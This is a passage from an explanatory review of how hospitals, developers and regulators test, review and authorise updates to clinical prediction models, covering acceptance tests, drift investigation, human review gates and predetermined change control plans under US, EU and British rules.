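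The study also did not test retraining as a hospital would use it. The software split the data at random, keeping the proportion of positive cases the same, so the cases used to judge an update did not come from a later period than those used to choose it. Drift was outside the study's scope. Most of the candidates changed the alert threshold or blended the deployed model with two others fitted to the same data, and were not retrained models. In a separate test with newly tuned models as candidates, BRIDGE reduced false improvements in all 12 comparisons but met the study's standard in only two, because it accepted so few updates.

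Simpler tests did nearly as well on the clinical tasks. Setting aside half of the 1,800 cases to judge the chosen update also produced no false improvements. This method accepted 46 updates per 100 decisions with a gain above the margin, compared with 50 for BRIDGE. A statistical test that repeated the selection in each split accepted 56, with 0.4% false improvements. Using the lower bound and the margin without cross-fitting also eliminated false improvements. A hospital could therefore get most of the protection from a test its statisticians already know.

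BRIDGE requires each update to improve the chosen measure instead of tolerating a loss, so a series of updates should not cause bio-creep in that measure while the population stays the same. Sunaryono leaves a guarantee for a whole series of updates to future work.

### Releasing an update with nobody involved

If a test is good enough, a hospital could release every update that passes it and have people review only the failures. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) argues for this arrangement outside medicine. Răduță and colleagues work for the software company FlowX.AI, and their system, SIFT, sorts business documents such as contracts. A lightweight classifier handles most pages and passes those it classifies with low confidence to a large language model, whose answers become new training labels. Retraining starts on a schedule, after a set number of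 new labels, or when a drift alarm goes off.

A candidate update then has to pass two checks. Its F1 score must not fall for any class the customer has marked as critical, and its performance must not fall on a frozen set of examples that the software never trains on. If the candidate passes both and is more accurate than the deployed model, the software can release it without human review. Otherwise, the update is held until a person reviews it. In the paper's invented example, a person reviewing a blocked update finds and corrects a group of mislabelled pages, and the next update passes.

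The evidence for the gate is thin. Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version on news articles, with business news as the critical class. The first classifier labelled 66.1% of articles correctly. Two candidates retrained with labels from two different language models each labelled 71.8% correctly, and the gate passed them. For a third candidate, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 60% of the business articles in the training data. Its F1 score for that class fell from 0.609 to 0.345, and the gate blocked it. These three decisions, one of them about an extreme fault, are weak evidence of how the gate would handle a slightly harmful update. The team did not test it on data that changed over time.

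The frozen set prevents bio-creep on the examples it contains, because each version has to do at least as well on them as the last. But a test that reuses the same examples every month will gradually favour updates that happen to suit them, which is again selection bias. The set also becomes outdated. A hospital that froze its examples in 2019 could not have used them to check whether an update worked for patients with COVID-19. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that the set cannot block an update that does worse on a kind of document the set does not include, and that a mistake shared by the language model and the frozen set would persist.

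A language model could also do some of the work on failed updates, as in the early system H-LLM. An agent with access to laboratory notices and staff memos might find a cause of failure that a statistical test would miss. But the language model in Gu and colleagues' imaging tests selected some harmful updates when used alone, so it would probably be safer to use a language model alongside a fixed test than instead of one.

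### Faults that a passing update can hide

The gate in the news experiment caught the mislabelled training data because its test examples had correct labels. When a hospital takes both training and test data from its recent records, both may have the same fault. In the invented CHARTwatch example, an update stopped alerts for patients with infections because earlier alerts had prevented their deteriorations. On the recorded outcomes, this update increases net benefit by 13 per 1,000 patients, and BRIDGE would accept it even with 1,800 patients. It actually reduces net benefit by about 9 per 1,000, because 350 of the 20,000 patients would deteriorate without a warning. Cross-fitting does not help, since all three groups of patients have contaminated labels. Feng and colleagues noted in 2019 that a cancer blood test may cause the same problem by changing what doctors do, which makes the correct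 answer impossible to measure.

A test can also miss harm to a group it does not measure separately. For example, the emergency department update raised the AUROC, but patients without blood tests lost their alerts.

BRIDGE's clinical results show what can happen when the measure leaves out clinic capacity. Per 1,000 patients, the updates it accepted found 91 more people with the condition and added 197 false alarms. This is a large improvement in net benefit, but the number of people flagged rose from 98 to 386 per 1,000, and a clinic with room for 100 referrals could not have seen them all. Much of the change came from lowering a 50% threshold, which had never suited a measure in which one true positive is worth four false positives. A clinician would probably have asked about the threshold before anyone built an update.

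How much the test can reduce false improvements depends on the choice of performance measure. With balanced accuracy, which averages sensitivity and specificity, only 0.3% of the updates accepted on any measured gain were false improvements, compared with 0.4% of those accepted by BRIDGE.

### Setting the rule in advance

Supporters of automatic release can reply that a committee looking at the same figures would often make the same mistakes, and that people can write what they know into the rule beforehand. Most of the faults above can be fixed this way. A hospital can test updates on patients whose care the model did not affect, measure performance separately for patients without blood tests, and limit the number of alerts.

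But each added condition makes the test more likely to reject a good update. If a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing for any one group of patients, its chance of passing for all eight groups in a test is 43%, assuming the results are independent. Small groups make this worse, because a group with a tenth of the patients takes ten times as long to provide the same evidence.

Rules set in advance work less well for changes that nobody foresaw. A new disease or a second model running in the same hospital can make last year's rule unsuitable without causing any update to fail. Feng and colleagues also found that their policies could not control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing good updates. They suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years and that an automatic test approve updates in between. With monthly retraining, about 24 updates could reach patients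 between reviews. That may be reasonable for a stable surgical model, but in 2020 a hospital would have needed to reconsider its rule within weeks. Experts should therefore also review the rule early when the patients or their treatment change sharply.

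## Hospital review gates: who investigates a drift alarm and approves an update

An acceptance test can reject a bad update, but people have to find out why the deployed model started to fail, by checking the data feeds and asking their colleagues what has changed. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota does this for Control Tower, the model behind the clinic's palliative care trial.

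### Twice-weekly checks at the Mayo Clinic

Control Tower estimates which patients at two hospitals need palliative care. It has 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. Four members of the data science team take month-long turns monitoring it. Every Monday and Thursday, the person on duty checks a dashboard, which takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong. The Monday check finds faults from the weekend, and the Thursday check leaves time to fix problems before the next weekend. The model's developer does not take a turn because their main task is to retrain the model when necessary.

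The dashboard compares the past two weeks of predictions and inputs with the training data. It shows how much each input matters to the model, so the analyst can start with the drift most likely to do harm. It also tracks missing values and the number of predictions per day, since a day with none probably means a broken connection.

Faust and colleagues used the team's emails to list 14 problems from August 2019 to May 2023. Nearly all were technical, such as a nightly database refresh that ran late and a server that restarted without warning. Only one involved drift in an input. The laboratory had adopted a new code for troponin tests that was not in the training data, so the tests appeared to be getting rarer. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the existing input.

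The troponin fault illustrates one of their objections to a model that learns continuously. As more results went missing, such a model could have learned a new relationship between the gaps and the outcome. They also object that it can forget what it learned earlier, needs ready access to outcomes and adds a validation step. They still think a team with enough time could retrain routinely, and should always retrain after a clear and lasting loss of performance that no data fault explains.

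The Mayo team could not measure such a loss directly because it monitored only inputs and predictions. It had planned to collect outcomes too, but dropped that work when it took on other tasks. The average prediction rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues consider too small to matter. If they mean percentage points, that is about 3.7 points over two years, a large rise for a model that gives most patients a risk near zero. Without outcomes, nobody could tell whether more patients needed palliative care or the model had drifted.

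Faust and colleagues explain who investigates a problem, but they do not describe a formal sign-off for retrained versions.

### When creatinine changes units

A constructed example shows what can go wrong if software retrains a model before anyone has looked for a data fault. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Some laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and others in micromoles per litre (µmol/L), so a normal result of 1.0 in the first unit is 88.4 in the second. Suppose an early warning score uses this formula, with all other inputs held constant:

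log-odds of deterioration = −4 + 0.7 × creatinine in mg/dL.

One Monday the laboratory switches to µmol/L without telling the team that runs the model. The table shows the predicted risk for a patient with normal kidneys and for one with severe kidney failure.

| Data feed | Model | Normal kidneys (1.0 mg/dL) | Kidney failure (4.0 mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old unit | Deployed | 3.6% | 23% |
| New unit | Deployed | 100% | 100% |
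| New unit | Retrained on new-unit records | 3.6% | 23% |
| New unit | Retrained on an equal mix of old and new | 5.9% | 18% |
| Converted back to old unit | Retrained on new-unit records | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Converted back to old unit | Deployed | 3.6% | 23% |

Once automatic retraining has enough records in the new unit, it corrects for the switch by dividing the weight on creatinine by 88.4, and the predictions are right again. If half of the training records still use the old unit, the update is less accurate. The figures for this mix assume that one patient in ten has kidney failure. Either update would easily pass an acceptance test that compares it with a deployed model giving every patient a risk of 100%.

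The retrained model becomes dangerous when an engineer notices the switch and adds a conversion to the feed. It now treats 4.0 mg/dL as an extremely low value and gives the patient with kidney failure a risk of 1.9%. Nurses would have complained within hours if every patient had triggered an alert, but they could easily overlook that alerts have stopped.

A reviewer would probably start with the list of inputs, see that typical creatinine had jumped from about 1 to about 88 overnight, and call the laboratory. Dividing the new values by 88.4 makes the deployed model accurate again, and nobody has to wait for outcomes. Until that conversion is in place, the hospital should tell staff to ignore the scores.

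The fault is harder to notice if the software discards impossible values, as eCARTv5 does. Every creatinine result would then count as missing. Retraining would produce a model that predicts without information about kidney function, and its AUROC might fall so little that nobody would investigate.

Software could catch most unit changes by comparing each input's typical value from day to day. The comparison should be separate for each laboratory, because if only one of three hospitals changed units, the median for all patients would hardly move. If someone has written this check, the hospital doesn't need a person to detect the change, but it still needs someone to find out whether the change is permanent and which other models use the same feed. A conversion that repairs one model will break another that has already retrained on the new unit.

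### Switching off a sepsis alert

Some problems call for turning the model off rather than repairing or updating it. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a model supplied by the electronic health records company Epic Systems. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the university did so three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many alerts.

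The researchers then counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's.

| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the increase in the last column came from cancelled operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. But even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% by the third week. The rest came from additional alerts, and Wong and colleagues did not test whether those were correct. Many may have been correct, since more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died. In that case, retraining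 would not have solved the problem. The nurses would still have had more alerts than they could handle, and treatment plans designed for bacterial sepsis might not have suited these patients.

A simple counter of daily alerts would probably have raised the alarm sooner than the nurses did. In the second week, the 24 hospitals together had more alerts per day than in any of the eight weeks before the first case. That was about a week before Michigan's pause, although Michigan's own numbers may have risen at a different time. People would still have had to judge whether the ward was safer without the alerts.

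The nurses complained about the number of alerts, but the model also had faults that were harder to see from the bedside. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an evaluation on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, and only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis. These results made the pause easier to justify, because the hospital was giving up a weak warning.

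Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, recommend a committee that understands both the AI system and its clinical use. The committee should also agree on a checklist and a monitoring process with the developer, which matters when the hospital has bought a model it may be unable to retrain. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who counted the alerts, heads Michigan's Clinical Intelligence Committee, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

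### Guidance that puts diagnosis first

Three recent publications advise hospitals and developers to look for the cause of drift before they change a model. The most detailed, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), describes the view of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. The group thinks investigators should work in three stages, checking first whether performance has got worse, then whether the patients or the measurements have changed, and finally whether the definition or recording of the outcome has changed.

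In one example involving an AI system for breast screening, a software update to the mammography machines tripled the share of women recalled for further tests, although nobody had changed the AI. The remedy was a new threshold for machines running the updated software. Retraining on pooled images from updated and older machines would have been slower and might not have solved the problem.

The order of the three stages suits a model with quick outcomes. In the creatinine example, confirming a drop in performance would take days, whereas checking the measurements takes minutes, so it seems better to begin with the data feed.

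The group also wants hospitals to judge the risk of drift by its speed, size, cause and likely harm. If a diagnostic or triage system drifts suddenly and severely, the hospital may need to suspend it and investigate urgently. If a screening tool drifts slowly and slightly, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. Rotalinti and colleagues add that an unexpected improvement also deserves scrutiny, which is good advice for any model that can contaminate its own labels. They are less convincing when they suggest that a sudden, large drift caused by a new policy or guideline would probably lead to an update "regardless of root cause", because the update would be a mistake if the new policy was a change of laboratory units.

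*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining as an option after an investigation and "not an automatic response to every shift". The paper cites a study that found worsening performance in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but cautions that these came from several fields and do not show how many pathology tools will decline.

*PRIME 2.0* (Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice in its checklist for research on AI in heart imaging. Developers should set the thresholds for action in advance, find the precise cause of a decline in performance, and then choose between retraining, recalibration and a different model design. After any change, they should repeat every test the model passed before its first release, which would help reveal catastrophic forgetting.

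All three publications rest on expert judgement. Yousef and colleagues say that nobody has formally validated their framework, and none of the three measured whether patients do better when hospitals diagnose the cause of drift before retraining. The troponin and mammography cases are still good reasons to follow the advice, because retraining would have addressed the wrong problem in both.

### From alarm to release

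A hospital could base a human review gate on these recommendations and the Mayo Clinic's routine. The alarm would go to an on-duty analyst with a list of people to call: the engineer responsible for the data feed, a clinician who uses the model, the laboratory manager and, if the hospital bought the model, the supplier.

Reviewers first have to decide whether staff can keep using the scores. The Mayo team uses colour-coded messages to tell them. Yellow means something may be wrong, such as the scores being a day old, and staff should use them with caution. Red means staff should not use the tool until the team has fixed a problem such as a completely missing input.

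The analyst then checks each site's prediction counts, missing values, units and laboratory codes. If the feed is sound, the analyst and the clinician work out when the drift began and compare the date with changes in guidelines, equipment and admission policy. Drift may have several causes at once, and Rotalinti and colleagues say that nobody has a dependable way to calculate how much each one contributes. The investigators should therefore record how confident they are in their explanation.

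The response depends on what they find.

| Finding | Response | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs changed, but predicted risks still match outcomes | No change to the model | Calibration and number of alerts |
| Data fault | Repair the feed | Inputs are back in their usual range |
| Outcome rate changed, but the ranking is still good | Recalibrate | Calibration and number of alerts |
| New treatment or disease changed the link between inputs and outcome | Retrain | All tests from before the first release |
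| Model no longer suits its purpose, or harm is likely and the cause is unknown | Suspend or withdraw | Staff have another way to find these patients |

If the response to an alarm is a candidate update, the reviewers need more than its AUROC. They should see the suspected cause, both versions' results on the same recent patients, and the results on patients whose care the model did not influence. They also need separate figures for groups that lack important inputs, the expected number of alerts, and examples of patients who would gain or lose an alert. A list of the largest weight changes is useful too. In the creatinine example, it would show a weight falling from 0.7 to 0.008, which should prompt someone to ask about units. An acceptance test can summarise part of this evidence.

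The update then goes through a silent trial, in which it scores current patients but nobody on the wards sees the results. This can reveal technical faults that old records would not, such as slow responses or a live feed in a different format. If 12.5% of patients should have an alert, a week with 1,000 patients is enough to notice a rise to 15%, but it is far too short to show that sensitivity has not fallen. Yousef and colleagues point out that no silent trial can show how the predictions will affect clinicians' decisions.

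Their framework requires a named clinical owner and a named technical owner to approve a model before it goes into use. The same two people could approve each update and the limits at which the hospital will withdraw it. The update could then go to one or two wards before the rest. If the number of alerts passes a limit, software should restore the previous version without waiting for a meeting. If that version was unsafe, the software should stop the alerts instead. People need to approve a release because its faults may be hidden, but a rollback to a version the hospital trusts can be automatic. The rollback must also restore the matching data conversions, or it may repeat the mismatch in the creatinine example.

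### The case against a gate

Reviewers may believe the software without questioning it. Yousef and colleagues describe a study in which AI assistance made pathologists more accurate overall but led some to drop a correct diagnosis of invasive cancer they had made without it. The study was about individual slides, but a committee looking at a dashboard of good results could make the same kind of mistake. As a safeguard, reviewers can write down the cause of the drift and the changes they expect before they see how the update performed. If they expect a new antibiotic policy to affect patients with infections, and the update mostly changes predictions for patients with kidney disease, they have a reason to stop the approval.

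Review also takes time that hospitals may not have. At the Mayo Clinic's pace, checking 40 models would take about 7 to 13 hours a week, not counting time spent investigating alarms. The Mayo team's failure to collect outcomes shows that busy staff drop this work first.

Expertise may be equally scarce. For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people who worked on AI in English healthcare between 2019 and 2021. They worried that hospitals lacked the skills to buy and manage these systems, and that staff who supervised them would get too little training and support. One interviewee suggested creating an "AI nurse" role. About half of the participants were regulators or worked in national governance, so the interviews are better evidence of what such people feared than of how often hospitals failed.

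The best way to save time is to automate routine checks and reserve human review for the updates that could do the most harm. A hospital might use limits like these, which are only illustrative.

| Change | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to the intercept, with the number of alerts within 10% of normal | Software, which notifies the analyst | None |
| Retraining with the same inputs | Analyst and a clinician who uses the model | Three working days |
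| New inputs, or a model that may influence decisions to stop treatment | Committee, after a silent trial | Four weeks |

Reviewers also disagree with one another. Faust and colleagues write that one team member might ignore a 5% shift in an input while another would want to act immediately. Their team discussed such cases by email. Thresholds set in advance would make decisions more consistent, but the team thought defining one for every input of a large model was impractical. A hospital could set them for the ten most important inputs and for the number of alerts, and leave the rest to judgement.

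Reviewers may also begin to approve updates without examining them properly. Neither Faust and colleagues nor Macrae measured how often this happens, but a committee that has seen twenty good updates in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. The hospital can test for this by occasionally submitting an update with a deliberate fault, such as a wrong unit, and making sure that it cannot reach patients. If the reviewers catch eight out of ten, their true detection rate is probably between 44% and 97%. Ten tests give only a rough estimate, but they would expose a committee that approves everything.

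Delay is the most serious objection to human review when patients are changing quickly, because every week of review can mean more missed warnings. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that slow action on fast drift adds to the risk for patients. Work can also slow down for reasons unrelated to the model. When the Mayo Clinic put IT staff on leave during the pandemic, technical repairs that normally took a day took up to a week. A deadline helps only if the hospital has decided what happens when reviewers miss it. If the deployed model is still reasonably safe, it can stay in use. Otherwise, the hospital can either suspend it or take an update that has passed the automatic tests and release it to a single ward. Clinicians should make that choice before an emergency.

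It may be unclear who is responsible for a bad update. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem* (2026), a paper on systems that monitor hospital infections, says the law does not clearly divide liability for AI errors between developers, hospitals and clinicians. A committee can make this worse if each member assumes somebody else has checked the data. A hospital can deal with the problem internally by naming one clinical and one technical owner for each model. For a bought model, the contract should also specify who investigates an alarm and who can switch the model off. The owners need the authority to refuse an update as well as the duty to sign it, so that they are not blamed for updates they had no power to stop.

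### Testing whether review helps

None of these publications compares patient outcomes with and without a human review gate. The Mayo Clinic's account has no comparison group, and the Michigan study counted alerts rather than harm to patients. The case for a gate therefore rests on individual faults that people found and on reasoning about faults that software would miss.

A direct comparison would be possible but slow. Hospitals could randomly assign candidate updates either to human review or to release after an acceptance test alone. Suppose that 20% of updates in the second group are harmful, and that review would halve this to 10%. The trial would need about 200 updates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three updates per model per year, a trial with 100 models would take about 16 months. Measuring deaths instead of harmful updates would require a much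 larger trial.

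## Pre-authorised changes under US, European and British rules

Hospitals can choose how to review the models they build, but a company that sells one has to follow medical device law. For a long time, the law required companies to go back to the regulator before every important change. American and European law now let a company describe changes in advance, have the description assessed once, and then make those changes without a new application. In the United States, this description is called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

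### From fixed devices to planned changes

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). The other two routes are De Novo, for new kinds of device, and premarket approval, for the riskiest. After a 510(k) clearance, the company needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily have such an effect, so companies tended to keep their models "locked", or unchanged after authorisation.

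The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in a discussion paper in April 2019. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main US law on medical devices, so a company needs no new application for a change that follows an authorised plan. The FDA gave detailed advice in December 2024 in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued this guidance the following August (FDA, 2025), again asking for a plan in three parts. The guidance isn't binding, so companies can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

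### Retraining before the guidance

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines how companies updated their devices under the old rules. It groups 567 FDA authorisations, the latest from mid-2023, into 416 devices. Companies had updated 101 of these at least once, most often to add a new task, such as finding fractures in ankles and elbows as well as wrists. They reported retraining only six devices (1.4%) on new data, and for three of those they gave no idea of how much.

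The true share was probably higher, because for another 22 devices the company reported a change to the model without specifying it. If all of these were retraining, the total would be 28 devices, or 6.7%. The count also misses any change that a company considered too small for a new application. Wu and colleagues suspect that retraining was uncommon because companies earned more by advertising new features than by improving an existing model, and they also mention the cost of new data and expert labels.

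The team then tested what happens when a company retrains a model for a new hospital. They trained models to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, one at each of three US centres: Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. They retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from another centre and tested it at both the original centre and the new one.

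| Trained at | Retrained for | AUROC at the new centre | AUROC at the original centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Boston | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Boston | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Boston | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Boston | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

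On average, AUROC rose by 0.075 at the new centre and fell by 0.176 at the original one. In five of the six tests, the fall at the original centre was larger than the rise at the new one. The team probably made this catastrophic forgetting worse by adjusting every weight in the network using only the new centre's X-rays. Including some of the original centre's images would probably have reduced the loss. The centres also had different reporting standards, so some of the change may reflect differences in the labels.

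A company that sells a single version to all its customers could help one hospital and harm another with the same update. Giving each hospital its own version would avoid this, but Wu and colleagues note that the 510(k) rules did not allow retraining for individual sites at the time. The 2024 guidance allows this if the plan explains which local conditions justify a different version.

### The three parts of a plan

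The first part of a PCCP, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The company also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether all customers will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the company can test. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

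The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company sets its acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If an update fails, the company must record the failure and must not release the update. It may repeat the test only if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

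The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. For example, a lower alert threshold and a new input might each be safe but together produce more alerts than nurses can handle.

The FDA wrote in its 2024 guidance that it "will consider PCCPs for AI-DSFs for modifications that are implemented automatically", but did not promise to authorise any such plan. (An AI-DSF is medical device software that contains an AI model.) It warned that such devices are more complex, suggested that companies set "boundaries or guardrails" for the changes, and recommended discussing them with the agency before applying. In all six of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer makes the changes.

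In one of these examples, which resembles an early warning score, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original version's. If a retrained model meets that standard, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. But if the new model can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this, because the plan did not include a method for testing it.

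The FDA wants companies to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. This limits bio-creep, but a series of small losses could still cancel out earlier improvements.

The guidance also lists questions for companies. One that is relevant to contaminated labels is whether errors in the reference standard (the outcomes or diagnoses that developers treat as correct) are independent of the device's errors. In the intensive care simulations they were not, because false alarms changed the recorded outcomes. A company that took the question seriously would have to look for outcomes that its device had not influenced. It might still overlook the CHARTwatch problem, in which a correct alert makes the label misleading.

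If a company doesn't follow its plan, the FDA can seek to seize the device or stop its sale. A company that uses a rival's device as its predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA authorised, not with later versions released under the rival's plan. This guards against unreviewed updates becoming the standard for other products.

### A plan for radiotherapy software

Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0 has an authorised plan. The software outlines organs on CT and MRI scans for staff planning radiotherapy, who must review the outlines and correct them where necessary. The FDA (2026) cleared it on 27 March for MIM Software, part of GE HealthCare.

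The false claim that the software updates itself comes from Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026), an article from late August. According to the summary that the FDA published with its decision, MIM will contact customers when an update is available and send release notes so that they can make "an informed decision about installing the update". GE HealthCare (2026) had announced the clearance on 4 June without claiming that updates would be automatic. The company did say that the software starts outlining organs automatically, which may have caused the confusion.

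The plan covers five kinds of change:

- new models for CT or MRI
- new models for cone-beam CT, a type of scan made on the treatment machine
- retraining on better data
- retraining with a network design that the FDA has already cleared
- using existing CT models on cone-beam scans

MIM tests every organ or other structure separately, comparing the software's outline with an expert's.

| Test | Standard | Extra standard for the last three kinds of change |
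|---|---|---|
| Dice score (overlap) | Above 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8 for small, medium or large new structures; based on past results for existing ones | Not clearly worse than the latest version |
| Average distance between the outlines | Below 3 mm | Not clearly worse than the latest version |
| Users' rating | At least 3 out of 5 | None |

A structure has to pass only two of the three tests. MIM used a similar rule for the clearance itself. Under that rule, the brain model's outlines of the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the two eyes cross, qualified despite an average user rating of 2.6, because they passed both statistical tests. A rating of 2 means the outline needs major edits, and a 3 means it needs minor ones that still take less time than starting again.

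The rule could also let a worse update through. A retrained model might do better on the Dice score but worse on distance, as Tent did on liver scans. It could then fail the distance test but pass the other two. MIM has further checks that might catch such an update, including a comparison with clinical guidelines, separate results for groups of patients, and a measure of how much of the outlines users would have to redraw.

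The plan is stricter on distance than the original clearance. The software's outlines of the sigmoid colon were on average 9.2 mm from the correct ones, and those of the bowel 4.4 mm. The clearance only required them to be about as good as those of an older method, which were 12.7 mm and 8.2 mm off. A retrained model with the same errors as the cleared software would fail the plan's 3 mm test and would have to pass both of the other tests.

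The summary's results for the male pelvis model contain an apparent mistake that a careful reader could catch. The sigmoid colon has a Dice score of 0.89 with the older method and 0.58 with the new one, but the confidence limit beside them implies that the new method is better by at least 0.26. Moving the older method's scores down one row makes the figures consistent for ten of the eleven structures, so somebody probably misaligned a column. The confidence limits look plausible, which suggests that the analysis itself was sound. But an automatic acceptance test that used the misaligned column would have compared each structure's new score with a different structure's old score.

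The test images came from seven US institutions, but the brain model's images all came from one. Given the pneumothorax experiment, a hospital could reasonably test an update on some of its own scans before installing it.

### Planned changes in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, medical AI must comply with the Medical Device Regulation, and the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. A medical device with AI counts as high-risk if the device rules require an independent assessor, known as a notified body, to check it. These devices include most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

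Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 43 exempts changes to a system that continues to learn in use if the company set them out at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The definition in Article 3 also excludes changes planned at the first assessment, so a model that people retrain every few months can qualify too. This is close to a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). However, the Medical Device Regulation still applies, and the company may need the notified body's approval for a change that affects safety or performance.

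Article 15 of the Act also addresses feedback loops. It requires developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This wording describes the false alarms in the intensive care simulations better than CHARTwatch's correct alerts, which are not biased outputs. It may also not cover a model that developers retrain offline every quarter, since such a model does not learn while in use. A company could comply with the article's wording and still have the same problem with its labels.

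Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of the system while it is in use. The people responsible must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They do not have to approve each new version, so a hospital could meet this requirement by having a doctor check every prediction.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. If that became law, the articles on feedback loops and oversight might affect these devices only through later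 changes to the device rules.

### The position in Great Britain

The British position is less settled. In 2023, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada published five guiding principles for PCCPs. Under these principles, plans should be focused, transparent, based on risk and evidence, and designed for the whole life of the product. The principles are only advice, so they do not entitle a company to skip an assessment.

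The main British law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, is based on European directives from the 1990s. Companies that sell higher-risk devices generally have to tell their assessor, called an approved body, before making substantial changes. The MHRA's reform programme for software and AI includes work on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Without a firm legal basis for these plans, their value depends largely on whether the approved body accepts them. Many devices also reach British hospitals based on a European assessment, so the EU's rules on planned changes matter in Britain too.

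### Models that hospitals build

These arrangements work best for companies that apply for authorisation. The FDA authorises a PCCP only as part of an application for a device. A hospital that builds a model for its own wards and never applies has no authorised plan, and the FDA does not assess updates to the model. US law also excludes some software that supports clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition for this exclusion is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, which would be difficult with a neural network like the Toronto mortality model.

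European law lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without review by a notified body, under certain conditions. For example, the hospital must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and it cannot pass the device on to another organisation. It must also review its experience with the device and correct any problems. British law has a similar exemption for devices that hospitals make and use themselves.

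The gap matters because a hospital can retrain its own model more easily than a company can. It already has the records and the software, and doesn't have to persuade customers to install anything. But requiring a full application for each of a hospital's 40 models would probably lead it to abandon some useful ones or stop updating them. As a lighter option, hospitals could write the same three-part plan and keep it, with a record of every update, for inspectors. This would force somebody to choose the tests and limits before seeing the results, though it would not stop a bad update in advance.

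### When a supplier changes the model

On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Many of these devices rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained, so a manufacturer may not control every part of its own device.

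If a device uses another company's language model to summarise patients' records, the device changes when the supplier replaces that model, even if the device's manufacturer does nothing. Such a change is hard to cover in a PCCP, because the FDA wants the plan to list specific changes and the manufacturer cannot describe a model that does not exist yet.

The manufacturer can at least plan the test. It could stay on the old version, run the new one on a fixed set of records and switch only if the results are good enough. But if the new version makes no serious errors in 300 summaries, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that the serious error rate is below about 1%. A hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a day could still have up to ten serious errors a day. The manufacturer also needs a contract in which the supplier agrees to announce changes and keep the old version running until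 the tests are finished. Without one, the manufacturer may learn about an update only when users complain.

### Continual learning as research on patients

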